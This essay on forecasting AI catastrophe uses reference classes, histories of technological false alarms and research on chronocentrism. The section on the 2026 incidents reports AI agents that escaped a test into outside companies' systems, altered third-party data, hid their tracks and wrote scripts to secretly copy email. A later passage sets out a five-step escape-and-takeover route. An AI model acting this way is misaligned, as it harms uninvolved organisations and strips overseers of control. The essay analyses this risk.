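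Many of the jumps had ordinary causes. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the speed of the crossing roughly quadrupled at once. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. The two AI trends the project examined, in chess and image recognition, showed no substantial jump, but Grace acknowledges that two isn't many.

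A jump in capability and a jump in harm can each happen without the other. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Yet Grace found that they were not clearly cheaper for a given explosion, and the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The capacity to destroy whole countries came later, as governments built thousands of warheads and the missiles to carry them.

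Harm can also jump while capability grows smoothly. For example, a virus might become about a fifth more contagious, so that each infected person passes it to 1.1 others on average instead of 0.9. At 0.9, one case leads to about 10 in total. At 1.1, if the outbreak takes hold, simple models predict that it will infect about 18% of the population, or 180,000 people in a city of a million. So a smooth curve of AI capability, such as METR's time horizons, can't rule out a sudden disaster, and a break in that curve wouldn't show that one was coming. Forecasters therefore need to look for thresholds in the harm itself. For AI agents, one obvious threshold is the point where nobody can switch them off.

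### The incidents of 2026

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test of their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The British government's AI Security Institute then found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, which involved real outside systems, according to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) reports that other agents reached an Australian health-statistics service and changed a third party's database.

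The harm was small enough to allow for trial and error. No report describes anything close to a catastrophe, and in most cases the damage was intrusions, stolen or altered data, and the cost of cleaning up.

Visibility is harder to judge. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The public knew by 23 July, when AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for continuity, because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and even fairly minor harm caused an uproar. But some agents looked for ways to conceal what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In another case, the company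 apparently knew for months before telling the public, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

Public counts of AI incidents don't settle which past cases AI resembles. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above its previous peak in March. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that a public database of AI incidents of all kinds added 148 entries for May to July, or about 1.6 a day. The two counts differ by a factor of seven, mostly because each organisation chooses what to record. As with NASA's near misses, a change in either count may reflect only a change in reporting.

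The incidents have also been recoverable so far. *On the Loose* points out that the agents at Hugging Face never copied themselves elsewhere and kept running on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have cut the power. According to the essay, this probably won't last. Future agents may be able to move between computing providers and pay their own bills, and some companies will probably build such agents because they are useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more alarmed about what has already happened. He told a conference in November that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

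*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written in Breakthrough Journal by people who come from debates about environmental risk, gives the opposite reading. It says that every prominent incident happened in a test designed to push the system to its limits, with some standard safeguards deliberately turned off. It compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to find out when it will fail. This is a good argument against treating the incidents as typical of the products people use. But the tests are rather poor examples of safe trial and error, because they damaged companies that had not agreed to take part, whereas a test pilot flies over an empty range.

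The incidents are weaker evidence on the main question than either side tends to suggest. People who expect continuity predicted that early failures would be minor and easy to spot. Most people who expect an eventual loss of control predicted the same about agents this weak, so the incidents do little to favor either view. They are stronger evidence against the view that companies already had their agents under control. What happens after each repair will be more informative, because trial and error requires people to learn from failures as well as survive them. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. This was a different kind of failure from the one in July, and OpenAI said it was uncertain about the cause.

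### Weighting the classes

A forecaster who can't settle on one class can use several and state how much weight each gets. The weight is the probability that AI will behave like a typical member of that class. Suppose someone gives 50% to general-purpose technologies, 25% to cultural changes, 20% to weapons and 5% to more capable competitors. With the estimates from the first table, the chance of ruin is

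0.50 × 4% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 10%

The competitors have 5% of the weight but contribute 4 of the total's 10 percentage points. Raising their weight to 20%, with the extra taken from general-purpose technologies, raises the total to about 22%, and cutting their weight to 1% lowers it to about 7%. Adding more examples of successful inventions would hardly change these totals, so it is more useful to argue about how much weight the small, alarming classes deserve.

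Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject this exercise. In a 2024 essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They have a point, since the 10% comes from placeholder counts and invented weights, and nobody should quote it as an estimate of the danger. But a policymaker who refuses to state weights still has some, and other people can't criticise those weights if they don't know what they are.

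The forecaster should then write down the mechanism that would break the pattern of the safer classes. For example, before people have learned to control AI agents, the agents might become able to keep running where nobody can switch them off. For this to end in disaster, the agents would have to copy themselves, obtain money and computing power, avoid removal, pursue something that conflicts with human survival or control, and overcome whatever defences people have by then. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Two people who disagree can at least find out which step they disagree about. The calculation covers only this route to disaster, and there may be others.

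Someone who uses this account to set the weight on competitors shouldn't also add its probability to the total, because that would count the same danger twice. They should say in advance what would change the weights. It would be a reason to raise the weight on competitors if an agent ran on computers outside its owner's control, or if companies took longer to notice intrusions. If companies start catching intrusions within minutes, and failures they have fixed don't return, the weight should fall.

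## How past warnings about technology turned out

Warnings about technology form their own reference class. Many people said that earlier inventions could end civilisation, as some now say of AI, and a forecaster can check how those predictions turned out. Optimists and pessimists have both done this and reached nearly opposite results, mostly because they collected different warnings.

### The case that alarms are usually wrong

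In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller responds to the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance above 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Mueller answers with a century of failed predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Instead the Cold War ended with almost no fighting. Mueller thinks today's alarmists are more careful than Morgenthau, because they can claim to have been 90% right if humanity is still here in ten years.

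A single 10% forecast is almost impossible to refute, and Mueller's list counts only slightly against people who make such forecasts. If twelve independent warnings each had a 10% chance of coming true, there would be a 28% chance that none did. The list counts heavily against people who were as certain as Morgenthau, because if each warning had a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of twelve failures would be one in a trillion.

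Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI as predicted technological apocalypses. The author jokes that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds supply, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

The essay's history also gives some support to the people issuing warnings. The author finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation. From the 1860s intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. That popular fear began right after the First World War, when weapons had become far more destructive. Some writers correctly predicted the bombing of cities, although they overestimated how much it would achieve. The fear looks more like a response to the change in weapons than a permanent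 human habit.

Dossier's nine scares come from Techlashed, an interactive timeline of moral panics by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University. Dossier concludes from them that every transformative technology "arrives wrapped in dread". The telephone is an apparent counterexample. Currier (2026) quotes Andrew Heisel, who reviewed more than 40,000 articles from the telephone's first 30 years for The New York Times and found no evidence of panic. Yet Cashmore's *Mediaphobia* includes the telephone in a timeline of major media panics because some people saw women's use of it as a moral danger. Both can be right about the facts, but if an anecdote or two is enough to establish a panic, one can be found for almost any technology.

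Such lists can also judge a technology's effects generously. Dossier counts the Reformation among the good things that followed the printing press, but leaves out the religious wars that came with it.

### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers hazards from 1896 to 2000. Asbestos is one of the best-known of its 14 case studies. In some of the cases, people ignored even "loud and late" warnings, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. A second volume, published in 2013, has a chapter on leaded petrol.

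Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that asbestos workers had a high risk of lung cancer. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and a Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when scientists already suspected that asbestos caused a cancer of the lining of the lungs, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in compensation and building costs.

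Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 public-health scientists warned a government conference that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States ended sales for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths and is worth $2.45 trillion each year. These estimates are rough, but unless they are too high by a very large factor, the delay did great harm.

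In both cases, governments took about a century after the first clear warning to stop the harm. But the warnings came after people had already fallen ill, and the harm built up slowly enough that governments could still stop it. Someone warning about human extinction can't point to earlier victims, and nobody could act on the warning a century late.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume covered only warnings that had been ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the 2013 volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They checked each case against scientific reviews, using international reviews where these existed.

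To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Counting the cases in their list gives this result:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
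| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease that American officials expected to ruin the 1971 harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings.

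The figure of four in 88 is correct by the study's definition, but it is easy to overinterpret. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, describe the study as finding that all but four cases were real or unsettled, although 24 cases were neither. The result also doesn't show how often warnings in general are false, because the study listed only cases that someone had disputed. It mostly shows that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm before there is enough evidence to tell.

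The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it is difficult to show that something is harmless, and doubtful cases end up classed as unsettled. At the time of the study, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) made a more serious criticism of an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that it classified many highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured values. Some of the classifications do look odd, such as listing the flavouring MSG as a real risk when American food regulators consider it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that false alarms are rare.

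The requirement that regulators must have acted is also questionable, because a false alarm can do harm even when they don't act. The Scientific Alliance objects to the requirement in a hostile review published by Cambridge Network. The MMR vaccine illustrates the problem. A small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, but larger studies found none. The case doesn't count as a false alarm under this requirement because no government restricted the vaccine, yet vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed the warning.

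The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. The following figures exclude the 13 cases that involve a partial view of the risk or a trade-off. Comparing only the four false alarms with the 28 real risks gives a share of 12.5%. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false raises it to 35%, and adding the 32 unsettled cases raises it to 63%. Neither addition is quite fair, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, and some of the unsettled risks will probably prove real. But the range reflects what the study supports better than four in 88 does.

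### Warnings that prevented the harm

The destruction of the ozone layer is one of the 88 alleged false alarms. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. By 1994 a book of environmental scepticism had called the danger exaggerated.

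Hansen and Tickner classify the danger from CFCs as a real risk. In slides, CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, credits action on CFCs since 1987 with preventing 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. CFCs also warm the planet, and CHE values the climate benefit of that action at €2.15 trillion over two decades. If the Montreal Protocol works as planned, most people will never notice the harm it prevented, and someone who looks only at outcomes could mistake the warning for a false alarm like "bicycle face".

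Anyone whose predicted disaster did not arrive can say that the warning prevented it, but that claim is credible only with evidence of what would have happened without the warning. Scientists have plenty of such evidence for the ozone layer, because they understood the chemistry, measured the loss as it happened, and saw concentrations of the main CFCs fall after governments restricted them.

The Y2K bug is harder to judge because nobody knows how much damage it would have done if no one had made any repairs. Pinker observes that many countries and small businesses did little and had no trouble, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. They are a useful comparison group but an imperfect one, because those countries often depended less on computers and used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. The fault was real, and in Sheffield it made a hospital computer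 miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome.

There is even less to compare for nuclear war. Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If that is why nuclear war did not happen, some of the warnings he mocks may have helped persuade people to show restraint. The interwar fears that Palladium describes also produced a disarmament movement and a treaty limiting warships, though they did not prevent the Second World War.

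### What the collections leave out

Sorting cases by whether anyone gave a warning and whether serious harm followed produces four groups:

| | Serious harm | Little or no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Asbestos, leaded petrol | Swine flu in 1976, "bicycle face"; also the ozone layer, where action prevented most of the harm |
| No warning | Birth defects from thalidomide, until 1961 | The telephone |

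Mueller, Palladium and Dossier collect almost entirely warnings about harm that never came. They also mix dangers that never existed with dangers that people averted, and worries about posture with worries about nuclear war. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume draws on warnings that came true. Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had classed as warnings about harm that never came, and argued that many were misclassified. All of these sources include almost no cases where nobody gave a warning, since people rarely write about a danger that nobody mentioned and that never came.

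Many of the lists were also compiled for a purpose. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* is a source for 28 of the 88 cases. By its own account, some of its "unfounded" scares involved a very small risk that people had exaggerated, rather than no risk. Hansen and Tickner point to leaked documents showing that some companies recruited experts to deny risks whether or not the risks were real.

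The closest thing to a neutral sample comes from the sociologist Allan Mazur. He took 31 health controversies of 1948 to 1971 from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless and checked, about a generation later, whether the warnings were valid. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were valid and 13 were not. Lawless chose the cases without Mazur's hindsight, so the list is less likely to favour either true warnings or false alarms. However, it omits warnings that never became public controversies.

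Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone were more reliable than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of media hype made no difference. These are only tendencies. The warning about DDT is an exception, because Rachel Carson wrote about it as a journalist rather than a research scientist.

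A simple count of true and false warnings also leaves out the scale of the harm. The 2001 volume lists BSE, or mad cow disease, among ignored warnings, and the 2013 volume lists it among alleged false alarms. People could catch it from beef, as the warning said, and British officials were slow to accept this. But the human form killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, far below some of the later projections.

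A list of past warnings leaves out the products that attracted no warning, and we need those to tell whether warnings carry information. Suppose people introduce 1,000 new products. A hundred of them attract warnings, and 20 of those turn out to be seriously harmful. Of the 900 that attract no warning, 9 turn out to be seriously harmful. Then 80% of the warnings are false, yet a product with a warning is 20 times as likely to be seriously harmful as one without. Listing the 80 false alarms would therefore not show that people should ignore the next warning.

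None of these collections gives a usable base rate for warnings about extinction. Mazur's 58% applies to health hazards, which scientists could often test on animals or study in people already exposed. Robin Hanson's demand for concrete reasons to expect a new technology to be unusually bad therefore applies to warnings too. Forecasters have to examine the mechanism behind each warning, and can use the record mainly as a reason to distrust anyone who sounds certain.

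### When acting on a false alarm is worth it

Even if most warnings are false, acting on them can be sensible when ignoring a true one does much more harm than heeding a false one. The swine flu programme of 1976 has enough real figures to illustrate this.

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because the shots appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The pandemic never came. Federal and state agencies had spent about $124 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million.

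The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. Suppose that a vaccination programme could prevent half the damage from another pandemic of that size, or $1.95 billion. The government pays the $224 million whether or not the pandemic arrives, so the programme breaks even when

probability of a pandemic × $1,950 million = $224 million

which gives a probability of about 11.5%. The programme would therefore be worth its cost even if nearly eight such alarms in nine were false. For a pandemic like that of 1957, which cost $7 billion, the threshold falls to about 6.4%. Adjusting the older figures for inflation would lower both.

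The result depends heavily on how well the response works. In 1957 the vaccine came too late for most people. If the programme could prevent only a tenth of the damage from a pandemic like that of 1968, the probability of such a pandemic would have to be about 57% for the programme to break even. Mazur adds that regulators lose credibility after a false alarm and find it harder to deal with the next danger. The calculation does not include this harm.

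False alarms can also cost more when they block something useful. After worrying results from animal studies in the late 1960s, American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for well over a decade. A 1993 estimate put the savings from irradiating just a tenth of the country's poultry at up to $50 million a year. Losing those savings for fifteen years would cost up to $750 million, more than three times the cost of the swine flu programme, and hardly anyone would notice the loss. Hansen and Tickner say that regulators can catch false alarms quickly, but this one lasted a long time. They doubt that irradiation was the best way to make food safer, since better hygiene could have achieved much the same.

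A response with fewer drawbacks lowers the threshold for acting on a warning, if it still works. In 1976 one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. That would have avoided the nerve disease and most of the lawsuits. Some experts later said that the director of the Center for Disease Control discussed the idea with a few colleagues during a break, and that they rejected it because people could die before the vaccine reached them.

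## Checking for the belief that one's own time is exceptional

Many of the people whose failed warnings John Mueller collected thought they were living at the moment when everything would be decided. Jib Fowles named this belief *chronocentrism* in 1974, defining it as the view that one's own times matter far more than any others. The science writer Tom Standage later called it "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history". The economist Bellemare, in *Chronocentrism*, compares it to ethnocentrism, with time in place of ethnicity.

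People who believe their own time is exceptional usually believe both that it is unusually important and that it is changing unusually fast. Either can be true without the other. The Cuban missile crisis mattered enormously, but technology hardly changed during its thirteen days. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half every year for a while, and most people never noticed.

Psychologists have mostly studied beliefs about change, because they can compare people's impressions with measurements. Beliefs about the importance of one's own time are much harder to test, since that importance depends on what happens afterwards.

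### Declines that begin at birth

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) draws on 177 poll questions that asked Americans whether people had become more or less honest, kind or ethical. More than 220,000 people answered them between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and respondents in 2019 were no more likely to say so than those in 1949. Answers from 59 other countries were similar.

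To test whether morality had declined, the researchers used survey questions that asked only about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect all day yesterday or had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If behaviour had been getting worse for decades, the answers should have got worse too. Across 107 such questions and about 4.5 million American respondents between 1965 and 2020, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers on average. These answers are self-reports, so they don't settle the matter. But cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory game in which each player gains by betraying the other, rose between 1956 and 2017.

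The date when people think the decline began is more revealing. In a later experiment, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people had been at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
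| 2021 | 4.27 |

On average, then, participants thought morality had held steady until roughly the year they were born. A 60-year-old and a 30-year-old who both believe this can't both be right, because they disagree about whether morality declined in the thirty years before the younger one was born.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad things about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. This makes the present look bad and the remembered past look good, while people have no memories of the time before they were born. This explanation also predicts that people should judge those they know well more kindly, and participants did think that their own acquaintances had improved. The researchers add that the illusion probably has other causes too.

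People misjudge changes in public opinion as well. In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Mastroianni describes a study he ran with Jason Dana. They showed 943 Americans a random 20 out of 51 poll questions and asked them to estimate how the public had answered each one in the earliest and latest years on record. The average guess overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on about 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For instance, participants thought support for banning handguns had grown since 1987, but it had fallen.

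Mastroianni reports bias on 98% of the questions, but with about 370 guesses per question, even a small average error counts as bias. One reader complained that this standard was too exacting. Participants got the direction of change right on about four questions in five, but they underestimated some very large changes. For example, the share of Americans who said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone Black, Hispanic or Asian has fallen from between 40% and 50% in 1990 to single digits, a larger drop than participants guessed.

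Participants old enough to have lived through the period were as biased as younger ones. So a forecaster's feeling that things are moving faster than they used to is weak evidence that they are, even if the forecaster remembers the earlier period.

### The present as a finishing line

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that most of the change is over. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied this in more than 19,000 people. In their first experiment, 7,519 adults filled in a personality questionnaire and then filled it in again, some as they would have ten years earlier and the rest as they expected to in ten years' time.

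Researchers compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds looking ahead and 40-year-olds looking back were describing the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The same was true of values and of preferences such as a favourite food or a best friend. In a smaller experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

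Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objects that the finding relies on people's memories of their past selves rather than measurements of actual change. The 40-year-olds may have remembered too much change, and the 30-year-olds may have predicted correctly. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and compared their results with a survey that measured the same Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the real change came to 0.52, the remembered change to 0.51 and the predicted change to 0.65. This supports their interpretation, although the survey used different people and a different questionnaire from their own study.

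A better test follows the same people and checks their predictions. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this with 2,390 Americans who rated their lives three times, about nine years apart. When these people predicted how much their satisfaction would change, 37.7% were accurate, 26.4% expected too much change and 35.9% too little. Harris and Busseri conclude that most people do not show the illusion, which is true only because they group the accurate people with those who expected too much change. Among people who were wrong, more expected too little change than too much.

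The direction of the errors may matter more for forecasting. In the same survey, younger and middle-aged people expected their lives to improve more than they did, and older people expected theirs to decline more than they did. Average satisfaction hardly changed for any age group.

The illusion also depends on which traits researchers ask about. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked 140 students in Poland about their past or future selves. The students thought they had become more open and outgoing but expected little further change in either trait. They expected to become more conscientious and emotionally stable, although they remembered little improvement in those traits. The researchers suggest that people know roughly how others change with age and expect to do the same.

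Culture seems to matter too. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, found that British students remembered an average change of 1.75 points on a seven-point scale over the past ten years but expected only 1.05 over the next ten. Chinese students in Macau gave almost equal figures, 1.20 and 1.17. Most of these students were about 19 or 20, so they were comparing themselves with who they were at about ten, and the British students may have been right to expect less change in future. But their age can't easily explain why the Chinese students differed from them. Haas and Omura (2021), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, likewise found a larger gap between remembered and expected change among Americans than among Japanese people.

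The newest study supports the original claim about personality, though it didn't compare people's views of the past and the future. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. But long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more.

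The work of Quoidbach and colleagues is weaker evidence for chronocentrism than Bellemare (2013) claims in *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*. Someone can believe they have finished changing as a person without believing that their generation lives at a turning point in history. If people made the same mistake about technology, they would underestimate future change, and would be more likely to dismiss a forecast of upheaval than to make one.

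### Technologies people did not grow up with

In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) come closer to testing judgements about technology. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes. Participants marked those they had grown up with and those they thought were contributing to a decline in today's youth. About 73% blamed social media and 54% blamed smartphones, but only 5% blamed radio and 2% novels, both of which had alarmed earlier generations.

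New things might be worse for children than old ones, so Protzko and Schooler checked whether each person was more likely to blame the items that he or she had grown up without. People were 56% more likely to blame those items, and the pattern held even among the 63 participants with doctorates. However, the effect shrinks by more than half once the analysis accounts for some items, such as social media, being blamed far more widely than others. Participants also read in the questionnaire that children today appear to be in decline, which may have encouraged them to look for something to blame. Protzko and Schooler make no claim about which of the technologies do harm.

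These studies are about morals, public opinion, personality, satisfaction and the upbringing of children. None of them asked people how likely a technology was to cause a catastrophe, or how important it was compared with earlier technologies. It's reasonable to suspect that people who misjudge change in all these areas also misjudge it in technology, but that is an inference, and an even weaker one for professional forecasters, who may have data that ordinary participants lacked.

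A direct test would be to ask forecasters in several decades the same question about the newest technology, then compare their answers with later assessments of what each technology did. If forecasters in every decade rated their own decade's technology as the most important yet, but the later assessments showed no such pattern, that would be good evidence of the bias.

### Doom, utopia and dangers declared over

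People who think they live at a turning point disagree about what comes next, and some expect the world to end. In a 2012 Ipsos poll of about 16,000 people in 21 countries, roughly one in seven said the world would end in their lifetime. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults said humanity was living in the end times. For many of them this is a religious belief that has little to do with any particular technology. One-off polls also can't show whether people today are more worried than their grandparents were.

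Others expect utopia. When the telegraph was new, many people thought it would bring an age of international peace by removing misunderstandings, according to an article in The New Atlantis on Standage's history of the invention. One enthusiast said it made distant nations feel like "members of one great family". By the 1860s, governments had used the telegraph to direct armies in the Crimean War and the American Civil War. Bellemare's own examples include Francis Fukuyama's claim that history was heading towards liberal democracy as its endpoint, and Jeremy Rifkin's claim that the world was entering an age in which jobs would steadily disappear.

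Finance offers the clearest cases of people deciding that an old danger no longer applied to them. *This Time Is Different* (2009), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's study of eight centuries of financial crises, describes a recurring belief that crises happen to other people, in other places and at other times, because today's lenders and officials have learned from past mistakes. Shortly before the crash of 1929, the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau. In the 1970s, banks lent heavily to Latin American governments, partly because they believed that countries don't go bankrupt, and in August 1982 Mexico announced that it couldn't pay. Before 2008, the calm of the Great Moderation encouraged similar confidence.

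These people could often point to a real change, but they mistakenly thought that removing one cause of crises had removed the others, or that no new cause would replace it.

NASA officials similarly refused to judge the shuttle by earlier rockets because those had carried no crew. People give "this time is different" as a reason to discard a base rate, whether it is reassuring, as when they say that AI is unlike every earlier invention, or alarming, as when they say that nuclear weapons have made great-power war obsolete. In either case, they should explain what has changed and why it matters for the outcome in question.

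### Why naming the bias refutes nothing

The belief that one's own time is exceptional is sometimes correct, and can stay correct for decades. Between 1945 and the early 1970s, governments in rich countries tightly controlled banks and the movement of money across borders, and those countries had hardly any banking crises.

Assuming that nothing has changed can be just as harmful. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep pushing most people back towards bare subsistence. This described most of earlier history fairly well, but Britain was about to become the first country to break the pattern.

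Suppose, for illustration, that 1 period in 20 is exceptional, and that prominent people call their own time exceptional in 95% of the exceptional periods and 80% of the ordinary ones. Hearing them say so should then raise the probability that the present is exceptional from 5% to about 6%. The claim is very weak evidence because people make it in most ordinary periods too. But it doesn't lower the probability, so the objection that every generation thinks this can't show that this generation is wrong.

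The same reasoning applies to Robin Hanson's point that nearly every big change was unprecedented. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to people's sense of their own importance and look for signs that are rare in ordinary periods. The 5% starting figure is invented, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

Accusing someone of chronocentrism also doesn't show how much harm acting on the belief would do. Bellemare worries mainly about policy. When the world's population passed seven billion in 2011, people who thought this meant permanent famine might have supported harsh limits on family size. He asks how confident anyone would have to be before imposing such a loss on so many people. That's a good question for a policymaker deciding whether to act, but the answer doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct.

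### Three checks

A forecaster can put three questions to any argument that the present is exceptional:

1. Would the same argument have persuaded people in 1900 or 1950?
2. Does it rest on measures that don't depend on the observer's date?
3. Would the forecaster accept it about another century?

For the first check, it helps to remove the names and dates from the argument. "Inventions are arriving faster than society can adapt to them" would have sounded convincing in 1900, after the telephone, the electric light, the car and the X-ray had appeared within about twenty-five years. An argument that would have worked equally well then can't show that today is exceptional. The claim that "a single bomb can destroy a city" is different because it became true only between 1900 and 1950.

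That example also shows a limit of the check. The argument about the bomb would have persuaded people in 1950, and they would have been right that the danger was new, even though no nuclear war followed. So the forecaster should also ask whether people at the earlier date would have been wrong to accept the argument. Passing the check doesn't prove much either. The AI agents that entered outside companies' systems in July 2026 had no counterpart in 1950, so an argument from those incidents is specific to the present, but that doesn't show how dangerous the agents are.

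The second check catches measures that make any observer's own time look special, such as lists of great inventions. Suppose that important inventions arrive at a constant 10 per decade, but the compiler remembers 20% fewer from each decade further back. The list will contain 10 from the latest decade, 8 from the one before, then about 6, 5 and 4. Invention will appear to speed up by 25% a decade, and a list made in 1950 would have shown the same curve ending in 1950.

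Mastroianni and Gilbert avoided this problem by using survey answers people gave at the time, not their later recollections. Child mortality, the number of warheads and the explosive power of a bomb also avoid it, because they mean the same thing no matter who measures them or when. METR's time horizon is fairly good here too, because it measures old and new AI systems on the same set of tasks. But it is evidence only of how fast AI is changing, and showing that the change is important requires other evidence.

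The third check is mainly about consistency. Someone may argue that this century is decisive because people now have technologies that could destroy civilisation. But if people survive, they will probably still have those technologies next century, and perhaps worse ones. So the argument supports the claim that humanity has entered a dangerous era, but not that this century is the most dangerous part of it.

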